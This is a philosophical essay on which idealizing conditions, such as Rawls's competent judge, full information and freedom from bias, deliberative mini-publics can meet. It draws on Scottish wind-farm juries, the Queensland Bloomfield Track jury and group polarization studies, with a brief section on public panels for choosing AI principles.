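# Which Idealizing Conditions Deliberative Mini-Publics Can and Cannot Implement

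## What philosophers ask of an idealized reasoner and what a mini-public offers

A deliberative mini-public is a group of ordinary people, usually a random sample of a city or country, who learn about a public issue, discuss it with the help of facilitators and give a judgment. Governments have convened mini-publics on voting systems, energy and medical ethics, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies began to commission them in the 2020s. In moral and political philosophy, idealization means treating a person as if she had better information or reasoning than she has, to find out what she has reason to accept. Philosophers call this imagined person an idealized citizen, and many hold that the acceptance of idealized citizens is what justifies a principle or a law.

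Members of a mini-public seem to actually do what philosophers only imagine an idealized reasoner doing. They read briefings, question witnesses, listen to people unlike themselves and have some days to think. Whether this makes them idealized citizens depends on what philosophers require, which ranges from the modest to the superhuman. They might count if an idealized citizen is just a citizen with better information and better reasoning.

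### Why philosophers idealize

A state makes people do things and punishes them if they refuse. Liberal philosophers such as John Rawls, Jürgen Habermas and Gerald Gaus have argued, in different ways, that this kind of power needs a justification that the people under it can accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states the shared core of their views as the Public Justification Principle, which is that a coercive law is justified within a public if and only if each member of that public has sufficient reason to endorse it. A reason is sufficient when some consideration supports it and nothing defeats it. People may have different reasons to endorse the same law, as a believer and an atheist might with a law on religious freedom.

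The principle concerns the reasons people have, which can differ from what they say when asked. Suppose a town proposes to add fluoride to its water. One resident objects because she has read a false claim that the dose is poisonous, and another objects because he sells bottled water. Neither objection shows that the measure lacks a justification. Gaus writes that real people may withhold assent out of "obstinacy, selfishness, laziness, perversity, or confusion". A theory that took people exactly as they are, which philosophers call justificatory populism, would let people block a law for any of these causes. It would also require a government to question the whole population before acting. Theorists therefore imagine people with their errors corrected and ask what they would then accept.

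Billingham and Taylor point out in *A Framework for Analyzing Public Reason Theories* that every such theory idealizes citizens to some degree, since there is little or nothing on which all actual citizens agree. They also identify an upper limit, which a theorist reaches when the idealized citizens simply accept the truth about which laws are legitimate, because their acceptance then adds nothing to the argument. Between these limits, a theorist can impose procedural conditions, such as deliberation under norms of good reasoning, or substantive ones, which credit citizens with particular values. Organizers of a mini-public can supply a procedure, but they can supply values only by picking members who already hold them, and the group would then no longer be a cross-section of the public.

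Philosophers disagree about how far to correct people's information and rationality. Radical idealization gives the citizen all the relevant facts, no false beliefs and flawless powers of reasoning. It is appealing because what people would endorse if nothing were wrong with their thinking seems the best guide to their reasons, and because perfect reasoners with the same facts might be expected to agree. But full rationality may not even be coherent for finite beings, who could never work through all their interconnected beliefs in the time they have. Moderate idealization assumes only adequate information and adequate reasoning. Gaus and others have moved toward it, partly because they worry that a perfected citizen's views are no longer those of the person she is supposed to represent. Billingham and Taylor add that the two labels mark ranges on a spectrum.

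No panel of real people could meet the radical standard, so any case for treating mini-publics as idealized citizens has to rest on the moderate one. The moderate standard makes that case easier to defend, but "adequate" has no agreed measure, so somebody has to decide when a briefing is good enough.

The requirement that each idealized citizen endorse a rule creates a further difficulty that no briefing would address, because mini-publics mostly decide by vote. Suppose that all 100 members of a mini-public reasoned as idealized citizens, and 70 favoured a rule. If the requirement is taken literally, the result counts against the rule's public justification, because 30 idealized citizens rejected it. A defender can reply that the ballot asked for the members' favourite option. Billingham and Taylor explain that, on some versions of the theory, a citizen endorses a law if she considers it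 better than having no law on the matter, and many of the 30 might say that. But a vote between options does not show whether they would, so the organizers would have to ask the members separately.

### From the ideal observer to the competent judge

Some idealizations in moral philosophy go much further than any in the debate about law. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that a moral statement about an act means that any ideal observer would react to the act in a certain way under certain conditions. Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact and is "omnipercipient", roughly, able to imagine every experience vividly and at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) describes the observer as also disinterested, meaning it has no particular interests, and dispassionate, meaning it feels no emotions. Firth acknowledged that any plausible description of such an observer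 would be "a partial description of God".

Critics have argued that Firth's observer is too idealized. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe objects that if the observer is so far from human sensibilities, it is unclear how anyone could learn its reactions or why they should bind anyone. Richard Brandt doubted that one could trust the moral judgments of a being without feelings. Making the observer wise does not help much. People who are not wise themselves cannot tell what a perfectly wise observer would choose, and if "ideal" comes to mean "always judges correctly," the theory becomes circular. A mini-public also could not recruit anyone who fits Firth's description.

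A year before Firth, Rawls published a far more practical proposal, parts of which read almost like a specification for a panel. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) sought a reasonable method for settling conflicts of interest, comparable to what inductive logic provides for scientific claims. He first defines a class of competent judges, then selects those of their judgments that deserve trust, which he calls considered judgments. Finally, he looks for an "explication", a set of principles that would yield the same verdict in each case if a competent person consciously applied them. Principles found in this way have a claim to be reasonable because they capture what good judges already do.

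Rawls's competent judge has four marks, each to a "requisite degree" that he leaves vague. One is intelligence, for which the requirement is low. The judge "need not be more than normally intelligent", because moral insight belongs to the normally intelligent person as well as to the brilliant one. The judge also needs no training in logic or mathematics, and the resulting principles must be ones an average competent person can grasp. R. M. Hare's later "archangel", by contrast, is an ideal moral thinker with superhuman powers of thought. Almost any jury-sized group of adults would meet Rawls's 1951 standard of intelligence, so his account does not support the objection that ordinary people are not clever enough for mini-publics.

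The judge must also know what an average intelligent person can reasonably be expected to know about the world and the consequences of common actions, as well as the particular facts of the case. The general knowledge is again a modest demand, but knowing the particular facts may demand more if the case concerns something technical.

The judge must also be reasonable, and Rawls gives four signs of this. Reasonable people use evidence to decide what to believe. Faced with a moral question, they look for reasons for and against each course of action. They stay willing to reconsider an opinion when someone offers new evidence or arguments. And they know, or try to know, their own emotional, intellectual and moral leanings, and make a conscientious effort to allow for them rather than assuming that prejudice will prevail in the end. Rawls requires this effort, but he grants that bias may still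 influence people who make it.

The last mark is sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict. The judge gains this best by living with the goods at stake. Nobody can have lived with all of them, so she must also be able to imagine what an unfamiliar interest means to the people who have it, without measuring it by her own preferences. She then considers all the competing interests together and gives each the care she would give it if it were hers.

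Rawls deliberately left what a judge decides out of his criteria for competence. If competence meant accepting certain principles, the fact that competent judges follow those principles would be no evidence for them. The same circularity arises when a mini-public's sponsor concludes from an unwelcome verdict that the panel was incompetent.

Competent people still judge badly when they are frightened, bribed or ignorant of the facts, so Rawls added seven tests that a judgment must pass to count as considered. The judge must be immune from all reasonably foreseeable consequences of the verdict, so that no one can punish her for it, and she must not stand to gain from it in any immediate and personal way. The case must involve an actual conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one. Preferably it is not especially difficult and is likely to come up in ordinary life, since people have had a chance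 to reflect on problems they know. Someone must look carefully into the facts before the judgment, and everyone concerned must have a fair opportunity to state their side, because without the facts a just decision would be a matter of luck. Rawls sets no minimum time for this inquiry, but a complicated question would plainly take more than an afternoon.

The other three tests get less attention from people who run panels. First, the judge must feel certain of the judgment. Rawls calls this feeling "certitude" to distinguish it from certainty, which is a relation between a proposition and its evidence. Second, the judgment must be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way. If a third of them decide one way, a third decide the other way and a third say they do not know, none of their judgments qualifies. Third, the judgment must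 be intuitive. The judge may investigate at length and may use a common-sense rule, such as that people should keep promises, but she must not derive the verdict by systematically applying ethical principles. Rawls excludes such verdicts because he wants to test principles against judgments, and a judgment derived from a principle cannot test that principle.

This last requirement is a problem for anyone who asks a panel to choose principles. In Rawls's procedure, ordinary judges decide cases and the theorist then extracts principles from their decisions. A group that votes directly on a general rule skips the judgments about cases that were supposed to support the rule. The exclusion of hypothetical cases is a problem for panels on technologies that hardly anyone has used yet. Both tests can be relaxed, and not all later writers on method have kept them. But as Rawls defined them, considered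 judgments are a model only for mini-publics that give verdicts on familiar cases.

### The view after full consideration

Political scientists who study group discussion use a related notion, the full-consideration attitude. This is the view a person would hold after unlimited information and unlimited reflection. Let A be a person's present attitude to some policy on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0 for complete opposition, 1 for complete support and 0.5 for neutrality. Let A* be that person's full-consideration attitude on the same scale. The closeness of the one to the other is then

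1 − |A − A*|

which equals 1 when the person already holds the view that full consideration would lead to, and 0 when the two lie at opposite ends of the scale.

The measure is simple, but nobody can compute it because nobody can observe A*. No one has ever had unlimited information or time, and another week of study would only produce a better informed A, still an unknown distance from A*. For example, a woman might start a weekend of discussion at 0.3 and leave at 0.5. If her A* is 0.7, her closeness has risen from 0.6 to 0.8. If her A* is 0.1, it has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. Her questionnaire answers are the same in both cases. Researchers who believe that deliberation brings people closer to A* therefore rely on a theory of why opinions change. On this theory, weighing arguments and evidence should help people see which policies serve their values and interests, whereas seeking approval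 or deferring to confident people may move them toward A* or away from it.

By definition, A* is the attitude that best fits the person's own values and interests. After infinite reflection, the seller of bottled water may still oppose fluoride in tap water, and understand better why opposing it profits him. Full consideration removes ignorance and confusion but not selfishness, which was on Gaus's list and which Rawls's tests are meant to keep out. A mini-public could therefore bring every member to A* and still not be a group of impartial judges.

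### What the organizers supply

Mini-publics come in several formats. A citizens' jury has roughly 12 to 25 members, who hear witnesses over several days and report jointly. A citizens' assembly is larger, often 40 to 160 people, and meets over weeks or months before it makes recommendations. In a Deliberative Poll, members answer the same confidential questionnaire before and after briefings, small-group discussions and expert sessions, and they reach no joint verdict. The political scientist James Fishkin first developed this format in 1988, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of participatory methods. Fishkin, Lengyel and colleagues (2022) describe its aim as showing what the public would think "under good conditions" in *The Kaposvár Deliberative Poll*, a report on a poll about unemployment. By this they mean that participants have accurate and balanced information, talk with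 people of different backgrounds, consider opposing views and feel free to express their own.

In *Deliberative Mini-Publics* (2019), Farrell, Curato and ten colleagues propose minimum requirements for a mini-public. It must be deliberative, meaning that members reach conclusions after receiving information and discussing it openly, and its members must be as representative a subset of the population as possible. The researchers insist on random selection but leave open whether organizers should stratify the sample or deliberately over-recruit groups that politics usually leaves out. They also hold that a mini-public should produce a recommendation and do more than poll its members. Read strictly, this requirement would exclude the Deliberative Poll, although researchers routinely group it with the other formats.

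Members learn from short written briefings and from expert witnesses, who answer their questions. On contentious matters, Farrell and colleagues consider it essential that an advisory group vet the experts and the briefing materials. When no neutral expert is available, they suggest balancing experts with different perspectives. Campaigners may also speak, provided the members know they are not independent. Most of the discussion happens at round tables of seven or eight, each with a trained facilitator who makes sure everyone has an equal chance to speak. One day may be enough for a simple matter, while a complex one may take many. More time is not always better, because members can grow too used to one another and those who drop out are not a random selection. Organizers commonly pay a fee or expenses so that people who would lose wages or need childcare can come.

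The parts line up with Rawls's conditions fairly well.

| Part | What the organizers do | Condition it is meant to serve |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by lot | Draw a random sample, often a stratified one | Sympathetic knowledge, since some members will have lived with the interests in conflict |
| Briefing | Hand out short, vetted written material | Knowledge of the facts of the case |
| Witnesses | Bring in experts and advocates for questioning | Careful inquiry, with all sides heard |
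| Facilitator | Share out speaking time and uphold ground rules | Reasonableness: reasons for and against, and an open mind |
| Small groups | Seat seven or eight different people together | Imaginative grasp of other people's interests; awareness of one's own bias |
| Time | Allow from one day to several months | Careful inquiry without haste |
| Pay | Give everyone the same fee and cover costs | Sympathetic knowledge, by keeping poorer members in the room; no personal gain from one verdict over another |
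| Secret ballot or confidential questionnaire | Keep individual answers private | Immunity from consequences |

This matching is an interpretation, since Farrell and colleagues mostly defend the parts of a mini-public on democratic grounds such as equality and inclusion. A facilitator who gives everyone a turn achieves equality even if no one becomes more reasonable. The table also overstates the match in one respect. Rawls could pick judges who showed the four marks "beyond any reasonable doubt", whereas a lottery can select stubborn or incurious people. The organizers hope that the setting will bring out the marks these members lack.

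Choosing members for their impartiality can conflict with choosing them for their sympathetic knowledge. Suppose a panel is to advise on nursing home fees. A member whose mother lives in a nursing home has the first-hand acquaintance that Rawls values, but she also stands to gain from a cut in fees. Removing her would protect impartiality but deprive the panel of its best source of sympathetic knowledge. Rawls's wording eases the conflict a little because it excludes only immediate and personal gain. Most members of a national panel have no more than a taxpayer's interest in the outcome, though the conflict is sharper on local questions.

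Certitude, stability and freedom from principles have no row in the table because no standard part of a mini-public serves them. Organizers could easily remedy some of this by asking members in a questionnaire how sure they are, and by running a second panel on the same question, with different members and witnesses, to get a first indication of stability. Such shortfalls are gaps of degree, which narrow with more time, more money or better design. Other shortfalls are gaps of kind, which remain for any panel of actual people, whatever the budget. The obvious example is the lack of unlimited information and perfect reasoning.

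### Why AI principles go to panels

An AI principle is a general rule for how an AI system should behave, such as when it must explain itself or ask for approval. The main philosophical argument for consulting the public about such rules comes from Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs widely hold to be fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even someone who had found the true theory could not convince everybody else by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful technology would impose one group's values on the rest. Gabriel considers three routes to fair principles: an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principles for different reasons; a choice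 behind a veil of ignorance, where the parties do not know their own position in society; and fair ways of combining people's views, including democratic procedures with voting and discussion, which can show that people have actively endorsed a principle. The methods developers use do not obviously deliver any of this. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025) found that three of these methods leave reasonable moral disagreement unresolved: crowdsourcing, which collects moral judgments from large numbers of people; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers; and constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles. A representative panel that has heard the arguments seems a candidate for resolving it. But such a panel meets only part of Gabriel's concern.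 Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, which may contain serious errors that nearly everyone shares, and a random sample of the public will share them too.

### The stand-in claim and a weaker one

People who appeal to mini-publics in arguments of this kind may be making either of two claims. The first, the stand-in claim, is that we may treat a mini-public's verdict as the verdict of idealized citizens. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) come close to it when they propose to move "from thought experiments to real experiments". A philosopher has to stipulate what people would conclude, and others dispute the stipulation, but a researcher can watch what participants do. Fishkin and Luskin do not suppose that the participants are perfect. They treat deliberation as a matter of degree, and think that everyday life contains a little of it and an experiment can produce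 much more. Still, replacing the stipulation with observed behaviour assumes that the remaining gap between participants and ideal reasoners does not matter.

The stand-in claim requires two inferences. The first is that the rest of the population would have reached much the same conclusions as the members if they had gone through the same process. This depends largely on sampling. If everyone invited accepted, a panel of 100 would estimate the views of an evenly divided public to within about ten percentage points either way, and a jury of 20 to within about twenty-two. The second inference is from what the population would conclude under good conditions to what it would conclude under idealized ones, and sample size has no bearing on it.

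The weaker claim is that the verdict gives some evidence of what idealized citizens would accept. The literature on ideal observers offers a respectable defence of it. In *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, Kawall (2006) concedes that humans cannot take up the standpoint of an omniscient being, but argues that they need only predict its verdicts fairly reliably, much as one can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate. As people learn the relevant facts and become aware of their biases, their judgments should come to resemble the observer's. Kawall also follows the philosopher Marilyn Friedman in holding that dialogue is the best means of exposing bias, since a prejudice invisible to the person who has it may be plain to others. That is a fair argument for small groups of unlike people. But the defence works best for ordinary cases. Kawall admits that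 in complex ones people will lack crucial knowledge and go wrong, and complex cases are the ones for which governments and companies pay for a panel. His example of a reliable human guide is also Dorothy Day, a Catholic activist who devoted much of her life to the poor, whereas mini-publics choose their members by lottery.

The two claims also need different support. Anyone who makes the stand-in claim has to show that the organizers met every condition well enough, and if two careful panels disagree, the claim is false for at least one of them. The weaker claim can still hold when panels disagree, because it treats each verdict only as evidence. But how much weight a verdict deserves depends on which conditions failed and which way the failure probably pushed the members. If a jury heard mostly from one side, its verdict is poor evidence if it agreed with those witnesses and fairly good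 evidence if it did not.

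## Information: three citizens' juries on Scottish wind farms

Researchers can measure how far a verdict depends on what the jurors heard if they survey them often enough. Most studies of citizens' juries survey jurors only at the start and the end, which shows that opinions change but cannot separate the effect of the witnesses from the effect of the discussion. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, avoided this problem by surveying the jurors of three Scottish juries at four points.

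### Three towns and four questionnaires

The juries met in towns that differed in their exposure to wind farms. Coldstream, in the Scottish Borders, had none nearby, built or proposed. Helensburgh, in Argyll and Bute, had a small one in early planning two kilometres away. Aberfeldy, in Perth and Kinross, had a large one operating within ten kilometres. Coldstream's 15 jurors met on 26 October and 16 November 2013, Helensburgh's 14 on 9 and 23 November 2013, and Aberfeldy's 18 on 18 January and 1 February 2014. A market research company recruited the jurors face to face and told them only that they would join "public conversations about environmental issues", so that people already engaged with wind power would not select themselves. Each juror received £170 for the two days.

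The researchers asked each jury what the key principles for deciding about wind farms in Scotland should be, and why. On the first day, the information phase, an academic gave an overview of energy and climate change, one witness argued for wind power and another against it, and another pair did the same for onshore wind farms. The jurors chose questions in groups and then put them to the witnesses. In the reflection phase, a break of two or three weeks, jurors had a handbook and the witnesses' written answers to the remaining questions. On the second day, the deliberation phase, they discussed the principles and agreed on a ranked list of them. All three juries had the same facilitators and timetable, but two of the five witnesses were different at Coldstream.

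Jurors filled in a questionnaire at the start and end of each day, and the researchers summed their answers into three scales. The scale for wind power and energy policy ran from −12, the most negative, to 12, and the scales for local wind farms and for wind farm planning ran from −14 to 14. For each jury, the researchers used paired t-tests to check whether the average score had changed by more than chance would explain, and Wilcoxon tests to check the same for the median. They also pooled all 47 jurors in a random-effects regression, a model that allows each juror a different starting level.

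### How much opinion moved, and when

Opinion moved most on the first day. Across all 47 jurors, the average wind power score fell by 3.11 points in the information phase, by 0.02 over the break and by 0.81 in the deliberation phase. The local score fell by 2.36, rose by 0.19 and then fell by 0.53, and the planning score fell by 2.23, 0.22 and 0.49. The first day accounts for between 76 and 87 per cent of the net decline, depending on the scale. In t-tests, all three first-day declines were significant at the 1 per cent level. The evidence was weaker in the regression, where the p-values for these declines lay between 0.07 and 0.12 once Thompson and colleagues allowed for jurors from the same town being likely to resemble each other. Three towns are too few to make that allowance with much precision.

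The pooled figures also hide large differences between the towns, as the average wind power scores show.

| Jury | Start of day 1 | End of day 1 | Start of day 2 | End of day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream (15 jurors) | 2.73 | 0.80 | 1.87 | 0.87 |
| Helensburgh (14 jurors) | 0.43 | −6.57 | −6.36 | −8.21 |
| Aberfeldy (18 jurors) | 4.28 | 3.22 | 2.11 | 2.28 |
| All (47 jurors) | 2.64 | −0.47 | −0.49 | −1.30 |

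Helensburgh had fewer than a third of the jurors but contributed roughly two thirds of the first-day decline on every scale. In Aberfeldy, no first-day change was statistically significant, and the jurors' view of wind power moved about as far over the break as it had on the first day. Much of the evidence that information moves opinion most therefore comes from Helensburgh, but the pattern holds without it. Among the other 33 jurors, the average wind power score fell by about 1.5 points on the first day and by less than half a point on the second.

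Helensburgh was also the least balanced jury. The recruitment company found that those who signed up but didn't attend were mostly moderate supporters of wind energy. Only one of the remaining jurors favoured wind farms throughout, and that juror reported feeling like "the only one". Since jurors chose their questions for the witnesses in groups, an unbalanced membership could affect even the information phase. There were also local causes. A nuclear submarine base near the town is a large employer, and several jurors kept suggesting nuclear power as a better option, a view that one witness shared. Because location and composition varied together, nobody can tell from these three juries how much each contributed. But the jurors were not just looking for support for what they already believed, since some in Helensburgh became more supportive of wind power and others more opposed.

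The reason opinion fell nearly everywhere is less obvious. Thompson and colleagues conjecture that jurors became more sceptical because the evidence made the subject look more complicated than they had thought. A more mundane explanation is that most jurors began mildly in favour, and a format that gives opponents equal time will pull such people toward the middle. That would fit Coldstream and Aberfeldy, but not Helensburgh, where the jurors began near the middle and ended far below it.

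### The Bloomfield Track jury

The Scottish researchers were following up an Australian study of a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a rough road about 30 kilometres long through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland. Environmentalists wanted the road closed, while many residents of the isolated communities at its northern end wanted it open. Participedia dates the selection of the twelve jurors to January 2000. The jury sat for four days: one for a briefing and a visit to the road, two for witnesses, and one for discussion and writing a report (Niemeyer and Blamey 2005, *Deliberation in the Wilderness*). Jurors completed surveys at the start, after the last witness and at the end, and ranked five options, from sealing the road with bitumen to closing it.

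At the start, seven of the twelve ranked closure last and two ranked it first. By the end, seven ranked it first and nobody ranked it last. Those seven recommended a staged closure over 10 to 15 years, while the other five wanted the road kept open with no further upgrade. Opinion on bitumen changed even more uniformly, and eleven of the twelve ranked it last at the end. Using the middle survey, Goodin and Niemeyer found in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003) that attitudes had changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion.

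The information phase may have had more effect than the discussion only because it came first and lasted three times as long. The Scottish juries remove the difference in length, since each phase took one day, but information still came first. Thompson and colleagues address the concern about order by citing studies of other forums, in which participants talked both before and after they received information and the information still had the larger effect.

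### What the verdict owes to the briefing

If the information phase accounts for most of the change in jurors' views, then whoever chooses the information, whether a university or an AI company that commissions a panel, has considerable influence over the verdict. The Bloomfield jury shows how easily that information could have been different. On the first day the bus was running late and turned round ten kilometres short of the river. The jurors got out on a steep stretch of road in the middle of the rainforest and never reached the communities that depend on the road. Niemeyer and Blamey regard the stop as a turning point. They think a visit to the communities might have strengthened the residents' case as much as the stop strengthened the case for protecting the forest. Two community groups had also refused to testify because they distrusted the process, so local politicians had to speak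 for the residents. The jury voted seven to five for closure, so one changed vote would have produced a tie.

The jurors still seem to have judged the evidence for themselves. Before the jury met, the environmentalists' most powerful argument was that soil washed off the road was killing the coral reef. Most jurors dropped this argument after learning that researchers had found no such damage. The majority came to favour closure for a reason few had considered before, which was that small repairs to the road would lead to larger upgrades and eventually to more settlement. Jurors who merely absorbed a message would probably not have rejected one side's best-known claim and then joined that side. However, they could weigh only the evidence they were given, and careful judgment could not have made up for the missing witnesses. Niemeyer and Blamey conclude that a jury should report its reasons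 along with its vote, so that others can see which findings would have changed the result. For example, the five jurors who wanted the road open agreed that it should close if anyone proved that it harmed the forest or the reef.

There is also reason to doubt that briefings alone would have the same effect. Thompson and colleagues describe a 2011 Irish study in which a control group received the same information packs as a mini-public but held no discussions. Its members changed their opinions less. Goodin and Niemeyer's explanation is that jurors think hard about evidence when they know they will soon have to defend a position in front of others. The two phases are therefore not fully separate. In Scotland, jurors discussed the evidence in groups and at lunch on the first day, and 88 per cent looked for more information during the break.

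*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) studied 19 forums, including the Bloomfield jury, and found that group building, the early work that gets members used to norms of good discussion, made the biggest difference to reasoning. Its index of reasoning compares how much each pair of members agrees on the relevant considerations with how much the pair agrees on what to do, and a group scores well when the two match. The index does not measure how far opinions move. A group could therefore score well while reasoning from a one-sided set of facts. Group building would help its members draw conclusions that fit those facts, but it would not reveal what the organizers had left out.

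### Juries that hear the same evidence and disagree

The Aberfeldy and Helensburgh juries come close to testing Rawls's stability condition, that competent judges elsewhere decide alike, because they had the same task, facilitators and witnesses. They began 3.85 points apart on wind power and, after hearing the same evidence, finished 10.49 points apart. Their lists of principles also differed, since the Aberfeldy jury, like the one in Coldstream, called for public involvement in decisions and the Helensburgh jury did not.

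A defender of mini-publics can fairly say that Helensburgh was a botched replication. Coldstream and Aberfeldy, where recruitment went better, started 1.55 points apart on wind power and ended 1.41 apart, which is decent agreement for two groups of this size. But small juries will be unbalanced in this way fairly often, even if everyone who is invited turns up. Suppose that 45 per cent of a population want more wind farms, which was the share among the 47 jurors. A random jury of 14 would include three or fewer of these supporters about once in every sixteen draws, and the chance of at least one such jury in three is between one in six and one in five. A random jury of 100 would almost never be that unbalanced. Recruiters can also select for opinion, as the Scottish ones tried to do. So far as the divergence came from the juries' composition, it is a gap of degree.

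Differences of place are harder to deal with. People in Aberfeldy lived near turbines, while people in Helensburgh only faced the prospect of them. Thompson and colleagues recommend that a jury advising on national policy draw its members from a mix of such places. This would very likely make the verdicts of different juries more alike by averaging over the differences between places, but it would leave open whether people who live with a wind farm know something about it that others do not.

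### Knowledge that comes only from living

One of the Bloomfield jurors reported that the site visit taught him little that was new but helped him think about "the big picture issues". The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati have argued that knowledge of this kind, which is not just another fact, is a problem for any theory that relies on a fully informed person. They were criticizing full-information accounts of well-being, which hold that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant.

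Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that a person choosing between lives needs to know what each would be like for her. Descriptions are not enough, because some of what matters in a life is available only to someone who has lived it, so the idealized person has to experience each life. If she does so one after another, her memories of the earlier lives change what the later ones are like. Sobel's example is the life of an Amish woman who has never known the choices that the wider society offers. Nobody can find out what that life is like while remembering a dozen others, because not knowing about the others is part of it. If the idealized person instead forgets each life before she begins the next, and recovers all the memories at the end, she must compare from a single point of view experiences that depended on her having very different points of view. There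 is no reason to think that she could recall each of them as it was, or weigh them all at once.

Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that what an experience is like depends on the character of whoever has it. A timid woman who wants to know what an adventurous life would be like for an adventurous person has to become adventurous, and she then loses her grasp of what it was like to live timidly. A fully informed person would need traits that cannot exist together in one personality. Even if some being could combine them, it would be so unlike the original woman that she could reasonably ask why its preferences should determine what is good for her.

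If these arguments work, the full-consideration attitude, the A* of the closeness measure, may not exist as a single value. This is a stronger objection than the familiar one that nobody has enough time to learn everything. A Helensburgh resident might settle at 0.3 if she considered the lives affected by a wind farm in one order and at 0.7 in another, and neither figure would be the correct one. In that case, more study would not bring her closer to A*, and a statistical estimate of informed opinion would have no fixed target.

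Sobel's and Rosati's arguments have less force against a jury on wind farms than against a theory of the good life, because they concern comparisons between whole lives. A juror has to judge noise, views, house prices and carbon emissions, and witnesses can convey a fair amount about all of these. But some of what a juror has to judge depends on experience, such as how much it matters to a hill farmer, or to a retired couple who moved to the country for the quiet, that there are turbines on the skyline every day for twenty years. The Aberfeldy jurors knew more about this than any witness could have told the other juries. Their opinions of wind power in general stayed positive, but their opinions of local wind farms fell by 1.44 points during the deliberation phase (significant only at the 10 per cent level). Thompson and colleagues suggest that local experience may have played a part.

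### Which information a citizen can fairly be expected to have

Moderate idealization avoids Sobel's and Rosati's objections by dropping the requirement of full information. Its defenders must then say which information is adequate, and Jason Tyndal argues in *Moderate Idealization and Information Acquisition Responsibilities* that they have not done so. Tyndal starts from Gaus, who requires only a "respectable amount" of good reasoning in the search for sufficient reasons. Tyndal accepts that this standard is vague and thinks the vagueness is harmless for reasoning. But the standard fails for information, because it matters which information a person has, not just how much. For example, someone who misses an urgent voicemail from her father cannot excuse herself by pointing to six hours spent reading Wikipedia.

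Access is not the right test either. Anyone with an internet connection has access to more than she could read in a lifetime, so a theory that credited her with all of it would be back at full idealization. Nor is relevance enough. A traveller at a rickety bridge would find an engineer's knowledge relevant, but nobody expects her to go away and take a degree before she crosses. Tyndal proposes that a person is responsible for a piece of information only if she is aware of the decision it bears on. In addition, at least one of four things must hold:

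- her society or profession treats the information as something its members should know, as doctors should know what is in the journals their profession expects them to read;
- a generally reliable source has told her where to find it, as when a home inspector advises a buyer to order a report on chemical spills;
- she has taken on a commitment that requires it, as a husband does who agrees to manage the family's bills;
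- the decision is exceptionally important and she has time for a thorough investigation.

Tyndal says that without such a ground, it is authoritarian to demand that she act on the information, because the demand relies on a reason she does not have.

Serving on a jury meets these conditions well. Before the jury met, many Helensburgh jurors did not know that a wind farm was planned near their town or that an earlier proposal had failed. They were unaware of any decision, so on Tyndal's criterion they had no duty to look into it. Once they had agreed to serve, they knew the question, had made a commitment, and had witnesses and a handbook to show them where to look, so it was fair to expect them to know the handbook's contents.

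The jurors' neighbours had agreed to nothing, and better briefings would not remove this difficulty for the stand-in claim. Suppose that after two days of evidence a jury accepts a rule about where turbines may go. If the government then tells a resident who was not on the jury that she too has reason to accept the rule, it ascribes to her a reason she could reach only through information she had no responsibility to acquire. Publishing the evidence would help, particularly if she already knew about the decision because of a real proposal for her area. But most people will not read a handbook on energy policy, and Tyndal's criterion does not obviously require them to.

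The criterion is also less useful to someone who has to write the handbook, because it relies on what a society treats as common knowledge and on which sources are generally reliable. People in a dispute over wind farms may disagree about both, and Tyndal admits that such disagreement will occur. His account also seems slightly circular, because he wants to explain which information is reasonably accessible, but his condition about awareness already mentions "reasonably-discoverable reasons". The criterion can still set a minimum. A briefing is inadequate by almost anyone's standard if it leaves out something that a reliable witness has pointed out or that any competent planner would know.

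Most of what went wrong in Scotland and Queensland was a matter of degree. With more money, organizers could have hired a second bus, replaced the absent witnesses with other residents, recruited more supporters of wind power in Helensburgh, and run each jury twice with different briefings to see whether the verdict changed. They could also seat people who live near turbines beside people who do not, so that the panel contains more kinds of experience than any one person could have. But each member still has to make up her own mind, and she learns of the others' experience only through testimony, which Sobel thought insufficient. No panel includes a person who has lived all the lives at stake and can compare them from the inside, and this is a shortfall in kind. So is the lack of a neutral measure of adequate information, since people who dislike a verdict can always dispute when the organizers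 chose to stop providing it.

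## Freedom from bias: twenty-one Deliberative Polls

Panel members who have heard balanced evidence can still form their opinions for bad reasons. They may go along with the majority to avoid an argument, or defer to whoever sounds most confident. Rawls asks a competent judge to allow for her own leanings, but a juror who tries to do this may not notice how much the other people at her table are influencing her. Critics who raise this problem think that talking in a group adds biases the members would not have had alone, which could be true even if the members are not unusually biased.

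### Why discussion might distort opinion

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave this criticism its best-known form in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), a working paper that became a journal article in 2002. He reviewed several decades of experiments and concluded that discussion tends to move a group toward a more extreme version of the view it started with. For example, people who mildly favour gun control come out favouring it strongly, and mild opponents become more opposed.

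The research began with J. A. F. Stoner's experiments on male graduate students of industrial management. Each student judged twelve problems about risk. In one, a person with a secure job for life is thinking of joining a new company, and the student had to name the lowest chance of the company being financially sound that would justify the move. The students then discussed the problems in groups and reached unanimous decisions. Twelve of the thirteen groups shifted toward greater risk. When the students answered again in private, 39 per cent had moved toward risk and 16 per cent toward caution. Later experimenters found problems that produced the opposite shift, such as whether someone with severe abdominal pain should board a plane. The direction of the shift depended on which way the group leaned at the start, and groups that leaned more strongly shifted further.

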